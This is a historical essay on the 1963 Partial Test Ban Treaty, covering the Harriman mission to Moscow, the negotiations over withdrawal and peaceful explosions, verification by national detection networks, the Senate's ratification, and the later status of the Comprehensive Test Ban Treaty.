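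### The talks of early 1963

Foster met Tsarapkin and Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, in New York in January. They made some progress on the automatic stations. Kennedy had objected that the three sites Khrushchev proposed lay outside the most active earthquake zones, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of them. He would not change his position on inspections, and wrote on 7 January that he considered them unnecessary and was accepting a few only to get an agreement.

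The governments published the leaders' letters on 20 January, which left both sides less room to change their figures quietly. When the British joined the talks two days later, Foster said publication might have changed the nature of the talks. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, he also objected that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had ruled out "technical" matters. He argued that nobody could say how many inspections were enough without knowing how the rest of the system would work.

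Kennedy had privately authorised Foster to settle for five visits a year. That reduced the difference to two or three, but American flexibility on the number depended on agreed arrangements for inspection. The Soviet delegates would not discuss those arrangements and were not interested in any number above three. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have produced a treaty, since other disputes remained.

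In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador, Humphrey Trevelyan, that he "would add not a single one", and accused Western scientists of helping to send spies into his country. A few months earlier Soviet security had caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had given the West important information about Soviet forces. Khrushchev's suspicion had some basis, since American officials had spoken of the intelligence value of inspections. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. A month after he spoke to Trevelyan, his government accepted the hotline, which required only a teleprinter in the Kremlin and would not expose that weakness.

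In the United States, conservatives in both parties attacked Kennedy's verification terms as too soft. The Joint Chiefs thought a treaty that banned even the smallest tests would invite cheating, and their testimony against it could have defeated it in the Senate. The missile crisis had persuaded Khrushchev to discuss inspections again, but he still did not trust inspectors, and the Senate was still unwilling to accept fewer inspections.

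Kennedy's senior advisers met on 17 April and kept the comprehensive ban as their goal because, according to Burr and Montford, they saw no alternative. That spring Kennedy and Macmillan wrote jointly to Khrushchev that a test ban was still "the most hopeful area" for agreement (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). The correspondence led to the Moscow talks, which Kennedy announced ten days before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement.

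## The Harriman mission to Moscow, June to August 1963

Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev in their joint letter that the test-ban talks had reached an impasse. According to the *Telegram From the Department of State*, they proposed either private talks between the chief delegates in Geneva or sending "very senior representatives" to Moscow with authority to speak for the two Western leaders. If either method brought a treaty close, the three leaders could meet to conclude it.

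Kennedy had also proposed sending a personal representative to Moscow. Khrushchev accepted on 30 April and suggested 10 to 12 June, but he addressed the test ban in a separate letter on 8 May. Kennedy replied that his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, would go, though not on those dates. The test-ban mission grew out of a different exchange, in which Kennedy and Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev again early in June. Harriman later cited that letter as the reason he was in Moscow, according to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*.

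Kennedy made the plan public on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that high-level talks on a comprehensive ban would soon begin in Moscow. He also said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. According to the State Department, Khrushchev later told Harriman that the speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt".

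Few people in the American government had known of either decision. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an internal account of how the mission began, traces the talks to Kennedy's private correspondence. It attributes the promise on atmospheric tests partly to a belief that the Soviet Union was about to begin another series of them. The Americans could not have been ready to run their own series before the summer of 1964, so Kennedy gave up little by promising to wait. But the promise soon looked awkward. In *Message from President Kennedy to Macmillan, June 21*, Kennedy reported a second suspicious event near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk and thought it increasingly likely that Khrushchev had ordered small atmospheric tests.

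### From four options to one

By 13 June Kennedy had chosen Averell Harriman for the mission. Harriman was an under secretary of state who had been ambassador in Moscow during the Second World War. That day he met senior officials to discuss what he might negotiate. They considered a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, a partial ban, an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Treaty countries. They spent most of the meeting on the agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, which the Defense Department preferred, partly to steer the government away from a comprehensive test ban.

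Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, brought up the partial ban. He and Rusk had apparently already discussed it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Harriman was not optimistic about the trip and called the test ban "merely a star on the stage of events". Others expected even less of a partial ban, because they doubted it would stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

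About a day later Khrushchev mentioned a possible partial ban to Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, who told the Americans and NATO. On 2 July Khrushchev made the offer publicly in East Berlin. He said the Soviet Union would agree to a partial ban because the West was obstructing a ban on all tests. He linked the offer to a non-aggression pact, but the Americans could not tell whether the pact was a condition. According to the State Department, officials in Washington started to take the partial ban much more seriously only after this public offer.

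The 2 July offer, as the memorandum quotes it, did not include the underground moratorium that Washington had refused in the Soviet government's 1961 draft, although Khrushchev claimed to have made the same proposal before. Thompson may have helped to remove that obstacle. According to one record, he told Dobrynin that the United States could tacitly hold back on underground tests unless it decided that the Soviet Union had overdone its own. According to another, this was only something the Americans could say. If Thompson did say it, the Soviet government may have thought it was informally getting part of what the moratorium would have provided.

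### The delegations and their instructions

On 9 July the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy, discussed the trip. Its file, described in the JFK Library's *National Security Council meetings, 1963*, contains a draft treaty and papers dating back to 27 August 1962, the day the West presented its draft of a partial treaty in Geneva. Two days after the meeting, Harriman left Washington with nine people. The most important were Adrian Fisher of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Carl Kaysen of the White House staff and John McNaughton of the Defense Department. The others were two scientists, Franklin Long and Frank Press, the interpreter Alexander Akalovsky, and officials for European affairs, Germany and the press.

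In London, the British government left Harriman almost free to negotiate as he chose. Harriman reported in *Telegram 233 from London, July 12* that the British envoy, science minister Lord Hailsham, questioned the August draft's articles on peaceful explosions and withdrawal. Hailsham dropped his questions when Harriman insisted on using the text their governments had already agreed, then admitted that he had been instructed to accept any partial ban the Americans and Soviets settled on. Harriman also told Washington that Macmillan had privately promised that Hailsham would oppose any moratorium on underground tests. The British and American governments agreed to take up the test ban first and the non-aggression pact last.

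Washington restricted access to the cables from the talks by marking them "Ban". A small group read them and met with Kennedy to revise Harriman's instructions. On 18 July the group consisted of Rusk, his deputy George Ball, Thompson, William Foster, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and a note-taker. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*, someone remarked that the delegation had "pact fever" and needed to be slowed down. Those present also rejected a suggestion to meet formally with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Kennedy instead asked for a list of the treaty's military disadvantages so that he could prepare for the Chiefs' objections.

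### The first two days

Khrushchev met Harriman and Hailsham in his Kremlin office on 15 July for more than three hours. According to Harriman, in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev greeted him as an old acquaintance and joked that the villa he had once offered him, along with a job as his assistant, was still waiting. Khrushchev then withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections, comparing Western inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. The Soviet Union would sign either a comprehensive ban without inspections or a partial ban, which it thought needed none. Harriman and Hailsham said they preferred a comprehensive ban but would accept a partial one. The three governments then gave up on a comprehensive ban for the time being.

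Khrushchev gave Harriman a short draft of a partial treaty and a draft non-aggression pact, and Harriman gave him the Western draft of August 1962. The Soviet draft treaty listed France among the required parties, although France was not at the talks. Khrushchev agreed to drop the reference but reserved the right to reconsider the Soviet position if France kept testing. When Harriman asked about China, Khrushchev suggested that he go to Peking, if he could get a visa.

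The next day the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, brought ten advisers to the first working session. Harriman brought six and Hailsham five. Harriman suggested comparing the two drafts article by article. Gromyko commented mainly on the Western draft, and Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that he had accepted most of it. The table shows the positions Gromyko took that day and what happened to each provision.

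| Provision of the Western draft | Soviet position on 16 July | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No tests in the three environments, or elsewhere if debris crosses a border | Acceptable | Kept, with an added sentence on a future comprehensive ban |
| No help with other states' prohibited explosions | Acceptable | Kept |
| Peaceful explosions in the prohibited environments under special rules | Unacceptable | Dropped in return for a withdrawal clause |
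| Right to withdraw | Unacceptable | Kept, in mostly Soviet wording |
| Amendments only with the consent of all three original parties | Acceptable | Kept, with a simple majority of all parties also required |
| Entry into force after ratification | Acceptable | Kept |

A ten-member drafting committee took over the detailed wording. According to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, it had six Soviet members led by Semyon Tsarapkin, three Americans led by Fisher, and one British official. The committee met on the morning of 17 July, and by the afternoon it had agreed on all of the first article, which contained the ban, except a reference to peaceful explosions.

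### Peaceful explosions and withdrawal

American engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. The Western draft therefore allowed peaceful explosions in the prohibited environments if all three original parties consented, or under a more elaborate procedure that the Americans had not yet presented. Gromyko said that any such exception would make the treaty look weaker to the public. Hailsham pointed out that the Soviet draft banned only weapons tests, so a government could still have set off an explosion in the air and called it peaceful.

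Gromyko also objected to the withdrawal clause. He argued that a state could always leave a treaty if its vital interests required it, and that a clause dwelling on that possibility would make a poor impression. Hailsham sympathised, saying it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage, but he noted that the Soviet Union had already reserved its position on France. The Americans had a similar worry about China, which had not yet tested a bomb. Harriman added that without the clause the Senate might refuse its consent or attach reservations that Moscow would like even less.

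On 17 July, Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Gromyko seemed ready to accept a withdrawal clause if the Americans gave up peaceful nuclear explosions. Washington had already authorised such a trade, since the Americans valued the right to withdraw more. The two sides still had to agree on when a party could leave the treaty.

The Americans offered to call the withdrawal clause a "duration clause". Harriman and Fisher gave the American text in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*. It began with the expectation that the treaty would last indefinitely. A party could withdraw only if another party had broken the treaty, or if a state outside it had done something the treaty prohibited. The withdrawing party would have to consult the others and give at least 60 days' notice. On 18 July Gromyko presented a broader Soviet version, which let a state withdraw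 because of "extraordinary circumstances" and did not mention violators, according to the State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*.

Kennedy's advisers disliked the Soviet wording. Ball observed that Moscow had justified resuming tests in 1961 in much the same terms, and he doubted that the Senate would accept such a clause. On 19 July Harriman proposed that only a nuclear explosion in a prohibited environment should justify withdrawal, and hinted that the talks might fail over the point. According to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, Gromyko answered that everyone would understand the clause to refer to explosions, but that it should not mention them. Rusk, in *Telegram From the Department of State*, advised Harriman to hold his position, because the Soviet version let a party leave on 90 days' notice for any reason.

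On 20 July Gromyko proposed that the circumstances justifying withdrawal be "related to the contents of the treaty", which limited the grounds without mentioning explosions (State Department, *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*). Two days later Harriman found a way to settle the remaining differences through translation. The Russian text would stay the same, and the English text would use "subject matter" instead of "contents" and "extraordinary events" instead of "extraordinary circumstances".

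On 18 July Bundy had said that the Soviets wanted a treaty and would accept American terms if Washington waited. By waiting, the Americans got a clause that tied withdrawal to the subject of the treaty, but they had to drop their demand that it mention nuclear explosions.

Peaceful explosions came up again on 22 July, when Harriman told Gromyko that Khrushchev had spoken to him the day before about Soviet plans for canals and for reversing the flow of a river. The Americans were thinking about a new canal across Panama. Harriman wanted it on record that a party could later propose an amendment to allow such projects, and Gromyko agreed without promising to support one. The change to a simple majority for amendments also helped keep that option open.

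The first article also needed more work because Gromyko worried about underground explosions that leaked debris across a border. The partial treaty would prohibit these, but he wanted to make clear that a later comprehensive ban would cover them too. Harriman objected to including provisions about a future treaty. During a short recess on 22 July, the American and British delegates wrote a sentence stating that the partial ban would not prejudice a permanent ban on all tests, and the Soviet delegation accepted it with small changes.

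### The non-aggression pact

The proposed non-aggression pact threatened the test ban treaty more than any dispute over the treaty's wording. The Soviet draft would have committed NATO and the Warsaw Treaty countries not to attack each other. NATO governments did not recognise East Germany and feared that signing alongside it would imply recognition. Khrushchev said that lawyers could find a form that avoided this. But neither Harriman nor Hailsham had authority to negotiate for their allies, and a pact made without the allies' consent would have damaged NATO.

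On 17 July Harriman accepted much of the Soviet draft as a basis for discussion and suggested two additions. One was a system of control posts against surprise attack, which Khrushchev had mentioned two days earlier. The other was a promise not to interfere with access to West Berlin, which the British and Americans had agreed in London to require. Gromyko said he was greatly disappointed. Harriman reported that evening that the Soviets might hold up the test ban to press for the pact.

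For several days the Soviets seemed to be making a non-aggression pact a condition of the test ban. On 18 July Gromyko asked for the two agreements to be signed at the same time, and the next day he called the pact the main difficulty in the talks. In a private meeting on 22 July, he warned that a clause on Berlin would make the pact impossible. According to *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*, Harriman replied that a pact would take long negotiations and that linking it to the test ban would stall the test ban. Hailsham argued that a signed test ban would make it easier to persuade the allies to accept a pact.

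On 23 July Gromyko asked whether the American and British governments were prepared to keep discussing the non-aggression pact and to seek an understanding, and both envoys said yes. According to Harriman, in *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23*, Gromyko then said that his government would not make either the pact or the test ban depend on the other. In return, the Western governments promised only to consult their allies.

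Harriman and Washington disagreed over how firmly to word that promise in the final communiqué. Harriman thought the Americans should accommodate the Soviets on the wording, since Gromyko had just made a large concession. Kennedy told him to insist on the American version because he believed Moscow would not break off the talks over it (State Department, *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*). Among other changes, Washington wanted to remove the words "with the object of achieving agreement" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State*).

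According to the State Department, Harriman concluded from the first meeting, on 15 July, that Khrushchev would sign a partial ban without the pact. He was right, although he could not have been sure. The Soviets gave way without being persuaded, since Gromyko still thought the treaty would be much weaker without a pact.

### The last three days

With most of the text agreed, American officials found a problem in the first article, which prohibited weapons tests "or any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments. This wording prevented a government from presenting a test as a peaceful explosion, but opponents of the treaty could argue that it also prohibited the use of nuclear weapons in war. Rusk and Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen thought this argument far-fetched, but Ball and others wanted to deal with it.

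The next day the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said that clearer wording would be worth two more days of talks. Kaysen telephoned from Moscow to say the delegation thought that seeking clearer wording would do more harm than leaving the text alone. Kennedy decided that Harriman should raise the matter orally so that the administration could tell senators it had done so, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* on that day's meeting. When Harriman told Gromyko on 25 July that the treaty did not limit self-defence, Gromyko looked baffled and said that the treaty dealt with tests.

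The final dispute was over which governments could join the treaty. The parties had agreed on three depositaries, the governments that receive other states' ratifications, so that a government could join through any that recognised it. Washington hoped that East Germany and Communist China would join, though it recognised neither. On 25 July Harriman sent Gromyko a letter setting out a procedure for such cases. Gromyko wrote back rejecting any ratification by Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan, which the United States recognised as the government of China.

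Harriman said receiving such a letter would make his position in the Senate impossible. He reported in *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* that each man took back his own letter. Gromyko then offered an oral understanding. The Soviet Union would refuse Chiang's documents but would not publicly dispute an American decision to accept them, and the United States could do the same for governments it did not recognise. Harriman asked whether he could describe this without naming anyone, and Gromyko let him use "x" in place of a name. Hailsham, who had learned of Harriman's letter only after its delivery, was angry and expected another day's delay.

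Kaysen avoided the delay by telephoning Bundy at the White House. The State Department's *Telephone Conversation between Bundy and Kaysen, July 25* records Bundy repeating the terms, asking Kaysen to hold the line and returning with approval. The three envoys initialled the treaty that day. Harriman had arranged for Rusk to sign it later, with senators present so that the Senate would feel involved. Rusk signed in Moscow on 5 August, 34 days after Khrushchev's offer in East Berlin.

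### What the small team contributed

The short chain of command saved time. Gromyko presented the Soviet withdrawal clause on the afternoon of 18 July, and Harriman had Washington's answer by the next afternoon's session. Hailsham's instructions meant that the British and Americans did not have to negotiate separately over each change. Meeting Khrushchev on the first day also helped, since he could settle inspections and the reference to France himself, while Gromyko would probably have had to ask him.

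Keeping the circle small also shut out people who might have slowed the work. On 21 July, six days into the talks, McNamara proposed a paper on whether a test ban was in the American interest. John McCone, by then director of the CIA, objected that the time for that decision had passed and that such a paper would leak. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), McNamara withdrew the idea. So late a proposal shows how little formal review the treaty had received since Khrushchev's offer.

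This way of working also caused some of the trouble at the end. After the negotiators had agreed on a phrase in the first article, Kennedy's advisers spent two meetings on it. Harriman's letter on accession surprised both Gromyko and Hailsham because neither had seen a draft. With more time for review, officials would probably have caught both problems earlier. Because the treaty was only a few pages long, the negotiators could still fix them in conversation, but that would be much riskier in an agreement with detailed limits or inspection rules.

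The August 1962 draft sped up the talks more than the team's size did. Harriman told Gromyko that officials in Washington had studied its articles for months. That preparation let him recognise unfamiliar wording at once and know what he could trade. Gromyko rejected the same two articles that Hailsham had questioned in London. If the two Western governments had not already accepted a text, Harriman and Hailsham might have had to argue about those articles in Moscow. Still, the Soviets had brought a usable draft of their own, so without a Western one the talks might have taken weeks longer but still produced a treaty.

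The Soviet offer of 2 July was more essential to the treaty than the Western draft or Harriman's role. The draft had been available for ten months, and by 13 June Harriman had already been appointed and had Kennedy's confidence, but he and his colleagues spent most of their meeting that day on a different agreement.

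## What the Partial Test Ban Treaty left out, and how compliance could be checked

The treaty that Rusk signed on 5 August has five articles, none of which provides for checking compliance. It creates no commission or inspectorate and does not require a party to respond if another suspects a violation. The first article, reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963), commits each party "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It bans explosions anywhere else, in practice underground, only if they cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the testing state.

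The parties could leave verification out of the treaty because they already had their own instruments for detecting tests. The United States had a network around the Soviet Union that combined seismic, acoustic, electromagnetic and air-sampling equipment, according to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

### Signals and instruments

A nuclear explosion in the air produces a flash of light, a radio pulse, a pressure wave that travels far as low-frequency sound, and radioactive debris that drifts with the wind. Debris is the best evidence because it contains substances that only a nuclear reaction can make. Water carries sound better than air, and ships can sample it for debris. In space there is no air to carry sound and the debris soon thins out, so instruments must detect the explosion's radiation. A well-buried explosion produces little that can be detected except seismic waves. According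 to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, both sides at the 1958 Conference of Experts accepted sound, debris, seismic waves and radio signals as the means of detection.

In August 1963, *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric)* gave the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee a secret estimate of what the American detection network could do. The table below combines the letter's figures with those in the State Department's *Programmed and Augmented Capabilities of AEDS to Detect and Identify Nuclear Tests* (1963).

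| Place of the explosion | Main signals | Smallest yield, Soviet Union and China | Smallest yield, remote areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, below 10 km | Light, sound, radio pulse, debris | 5 kilotons | 200–500 kilotons |
| Air, 20–50 km | Light, sound, radio pulse, debris | 5–50 kilotons | 200 to 1,000 kilotons or more |
| Space, 10,000–100,000 km | Radiation | 1 kiloton | 1 kiloton |
| Space, 300,000–1,000,000 km | Radiation | 10–100 kilotons | 10–100 kilotons |
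| Under water | Sound, seismic waves, debris | 0.5 kilotons | 0.5–10 kilotons |
| Underground | Seismic waves | 1 kiloton in granite, 10–20 in dry sediment (Soviet Union only) | No estimate |

The figures for air and space are for identification, meaning a 60 to 90 percent chance of recognising the explosion as nuclear. Those for explosions above 10 kilometres are based on equipment that the Americans expected to have by mid-1964. The figures for underwater and underground explosions are only for detection, meaning that instruments would register an event but not necessarily show what it was.

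Gilpatric warned against treating these thresholds as sharp lines. Even a test that the network had a three-in-four chance of identifying might escape identification. A government that wanted better than a one-in-four chance of escaping would have to test a much smaller bomb, and would probably learn less from it.

American monitoring was weakest over the remote oceans of the Southern Hemisphere, where the Americans could have failed to identify an explosion many times larger than the Hiroshima bomb. Gilpatric thought the Soviet Union or China would have great difficulty carrying out a useful secret test so far from home. More ground stations could lower the threshold at low altitude to about 40 kilotons.

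Satellites could extend the coverage, especially in space. Gilpatric wrote that sufficiently sensitive ones would force a cheater to test tens or even hundreds of millions of kilometres from the Earth. The government had not yet decided to build a full system, but it planned to launch an experimental satellite in September or October. The first two satellites of the Vela programme went into orbit in mid-October, days after the treaty took effect. Photographic satellites could also show test preparations on the ground. According to the National Security Archive, pictures of China's test site helped Rusk announce the first Chinese test several weeks before it happened in October 1964.

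In September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of South Africa, the pattern of light that a nuclear explosion in the air produces. *Nuclear Explosions 1945-1998* (Bergkvist and Ferm, 2000) reports speculation that South Africa, Israel or both had tested a bomb, but nobody recorded fallout, and South Africa has said that it never tested one. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, an Atomic Archive summary, lists both countries among the treaty's signatories. A test by either would have broken the treaty, which provided no procedure for determining whether one had taken place.

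### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

According to Gilpatric's figures, American instruments could detect smaller explosions in Soviet granite than they could identify in the air above it. But it was hard to prove that an underground signal came from a bomb. Explosions and earthquakes both produce P-waves, compression waves that reach a distant station before any others. Richards and Zavales found that, with few exceptions, the experts of 1958 to 1963 used only these waves to tell the two apart.

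The first-motion test depended on the start of the P-wave. If the wave was weak or the station noisy, nobody could tell whether the ground had first moved up or down. After the HARDTACK II tests, American seismologists concluded that the first movement had to be at least three times as large as the background noise, rather than twice. Western experts also worried about tampering, because a station's staff could swap a few wires and make an explosion's upward movement look like the downward movement of an earthquake.

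The Rainier test of 1957 showed how easily an explosion's seismic signal could be lost among those of earthquakes. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected the test no farther than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a record from Alaska. That record contained many other signals of similar size within the same 24 hours. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as Rainier's, so a seismologist who did not already know the time and place of the explosion would have had trouble picking it out.

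Seismology improved quickly once governments paid for it. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s it had reached the level that the United States had wanted in 1963 for a comprehensive ban, although nobody had built the network planned in Geneva. By then the treaty had excluded underground tests.

### Whether speed narrowed the treaty

The treaty seems to support the general claim that governments in a hurry limit only what they can check with national technical means. American offers had followed this principle since Eisenhower's partial proposal of 1959. *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement* (Kennedy, 1961) offered to rely on "existing means of detection" for a ban on atmospheric tests.

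However, the treaty did not exactly match what the instruments could do. It banned tests in remote areas, even though the American network might have failed to identify them. It also allowed even the largest underground explosions, which would have been easier to tell from earthquakes because few earthquakes are that strong. The negotiators could have considered a limit on these, though they would have had to agree on how to convert a seismic signal into kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons in a 1974 treaty. According to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2009 study by the Congressional Research Service, the United States later insisted on stronger verification, and the Senate did not approve that treaty until 1990.

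The ban's narrow scope probably helped negotiators finish quickly in July 1963, and there is little evidence that their hurry narrowed it. Both sides had already proposed partial treaties before the missile crisis because they were deadlocked over inspectors. According to the State Department's *Events Leading up to the Harriman Moscow Mission*, Khrushchev blamed the lack of a wider treaty on Western demands for "large-scale inspection of our territory" in his East Berlin speech. More time in Moscow would probably not have widened the ban, since Khrushchev no longer accepted any inspections.

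The 1972 limits on American and Soviet missile launchers took two and a half years to negotiate, and they also relied on national technical means, so fast agreements are not alone in doing so. Inspectors were one obstacle to a ban on underground tests, and another was that the American armed services wanted to continue the tests.

### The Joint Chiefs' conditions and the Senate vote

The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the treaty only after the negotiators had finished it. In their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August 1963, they judged that the Soviet Union was ahead in very powerful weapons and the United States probably ahead in very small ones. They feared that the treaty would make the Soviet lead permanent while allowing the Soviet Union to catch up in small weapons through underground testing.

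The Joint Chiefs expected the Soviet Union to cheat whenever it could do so with reasonable safety, but they did not demand certain detection. They concluded that successful cheating would not seriously change the military balance if the United States took precautions, so they could accept imperfect monitoring. They accepted it more easily because they saw large political benefits in the treaty, including a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing.

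Their support depended on four precautions, which they called safeguards:

- a comprehensive and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep scientists
- readiness to resume atmospheric testing promptly
- better monitoring of the treaty and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity

The Chiefs worried most about "euphoria" in the West, which they thought would weaken the willingness to spend on defence. The safeguards were partly meant to prevent this.

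Senators wanted proof that the administration would honour the conditions. The majority leader, Mike Mansfield, and the minority leader, Everett Dirksen, met Kennedy, who gave them written assurances on 10 September. CRS considers these assurances instrumental in winning over Dirksen, a Republican, and with him the Senate. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the treaty needed. It entered into force on 10 October, 66 days after the signing.

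The first safeguard set back arms control because it committed the United States to underground testing, which the treaty had not banned. According to the State Department memorandum, Moscow must have seen the safeguards as a "low blow", since Thompson might have told Dobrynin that the Americans would limit underground testing. The administration also wanted room to interpret the treaty. An editorial note to Gilpatric's letter records that Bundy wanted to keep the American definition of an underground test vague, because nobody knew what tests the country would need in ten years.

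In 1976 President Ford reduced the third safeguard to keeping a basic capability for atmospheric tests, and in 1993 Congress barred spending even on that. The underground testing programme continued until 1992.

### Testing after 1963

Bergkvist and Ferm compiled their list for the Swedish defence research establishment and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Their yearly counts include the two bombs dropped on Japan and add up as follows.

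| Years | Air, space and under water | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1962 | 457 | 95 |
| 1963 | 4 | 46 |
| 1964–1998 | 69 | 1,381 |

The three original parties carried out none of the 69 later explosions above ground. France carried out 46, the last in 1974, and China carried out 23, the last in 1980. Neither had signed the treaty. Burr and Montford report that both governments considered it hypocritical because the superpowers had banned such tests only after conducting many themselves.

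The treaty still achieved much of what the public had demanded. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union set off 117 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. The world total did not exceed ten in any year after 1963. Fallout declined accordingly, though the number of explosions is only a rough guide to it because yields vary enormously. Burr and Montford call the end of superpower atmospheric testing a significant success for public health. They cite a tentative American government study from 2001 that found fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

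The treaty did much less to limit weapons. It prevented the parties from testing very powerful bombs in the open and from studying some effects of nuclear explosions, but they could develop most other weapons underground. In 1971 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, said the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles would have been far less effective without the tests conducted since 1963. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty did not constrain the superpowers' weapons development.

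Underground testing also led to breaches of the rule on debris. Between 1966 and 1990, Swedish instruments recorded radioactivity from six Soviet and two American underground tests, and Bergkvist and Ferm count these leaks as violations. Sweden could detect the leaks without inspectors, but the treaty named no body that could rule on them.

Another dispute concerned the treaty's ban on taking part in other states' prohibited tests. The United States was monitoring French atmospheric tests in the Pacific, partly to learn about the effects of nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive (2013), State Department officials objected in 1972 that the monitoring amounted to participation, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, allowed it to continue.

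### The comprehensive ban in 2026

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996. Unlike the 1963 treaty, it has both an international monitoring network and a procedure for on-site inspections. The network's design includes 170 seismic stations, the same number as the control posts that experts recommended in 1958. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, told reporters in April 2026 that the network could detect even a relatively small nuclear weapons explosion anywhere in the world, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

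The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force. By September 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. But 44 named states must ratify it before it takes effect, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The 1963 treaty needed ratification only by the three states that had negotiated it.

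In the meantime, the United States, Russia and China have relied on voluntary moratoriums, which have become less secure. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume testing for the first time since 1992. He accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to test "on an equal basis". Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, replied that Russia would test only if the United States did so first. China says it still observes its moratorium, but the State Department has publicly questioned Russian and Chinese activities since 2019.

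On 31 August 2026 the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the General Assembly that a return to testing could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

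## Whether the missile crisis caused the treaty

Short histories often present the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a result of the missile crisis. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), the crisis "deeply shook the leaders on both sides" and so provided the first impetus for nuclear arms control. In this account, fear changed the terms Kennedy and Khrushchev would accept, which made a treaty possible.

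The crisis did not start the push for a test ban. Negotiators had been meeting since 1958, and Kennedy had supported a ban since 1956, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. A weaker claim is that the crisis ended a long deadlock and so led to the treaty.

*Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011), an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, defends a version of the weaker claim. Weil distinguishes learning, in which a leader changes his beliefs about international politics, from adaptation, in which he changes only his tactics. He traces Khrushchev's approach toward the United States year by year from 1955 to 1963, and weighs the nuclear balance, relations with China and Soviet domestic politics as alternative explanations. He concludes that leaders are most likely to learn after a "formative event", and that the missile crisis was one for Khrushchev.

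Weil admits that nobody can observe beliefs directly, so a softer policy may reflect a new tactic rather than a change in belief. He also notes that the Soviet Union was accommodating in the test-ban talks throughout the Berlin crisis that began in 1958. Khrushchev could apparently threaten the West over Berlin while bargaining over nuclear tests, so he did not need new beliefs to sign a test ban.

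### What the crisis changed

Few historians dispute that the crisis was frightening. Békés and Kalmár (2014) separate real Cold War crises from "pseudo-crises" in *Hruscsov, a kubai rakétaválság és a szovjet blokk*, and count Cuba among the real ones. On 30 October 1962, two days after the crisis ended, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy proposing that they end all nuclear testing and agree a non-aggression treaty between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, or even dissolve both alliances. The letter shows that he wanted to improve relations quickly, though he also needed to recover prestige after withdrawing his missiles.

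It is much harder to show that fear changed the terms. Before he knew about the missiles, Kennedy had already hoped for a partial ban by 1 January 1963, and the draft Harriman took to Moscow dated from August 1962. The Americans did reduce the number of inspections they wanted, but mainly because of their seismic research.

After the crisis, in December 1962, Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections, but this was a concession towards a comprehensive ban, and he had withdrawn it by the time he met Harriman. He refused to consider a partial ban until late spring 1963, according to Burr and Montford, who cite William Taubman's biography of Khrushchev. He publicly offered a partial ban 247 days after the crisis ended. If fear of war had made him willing to accept one, he had little reason to wait so long.

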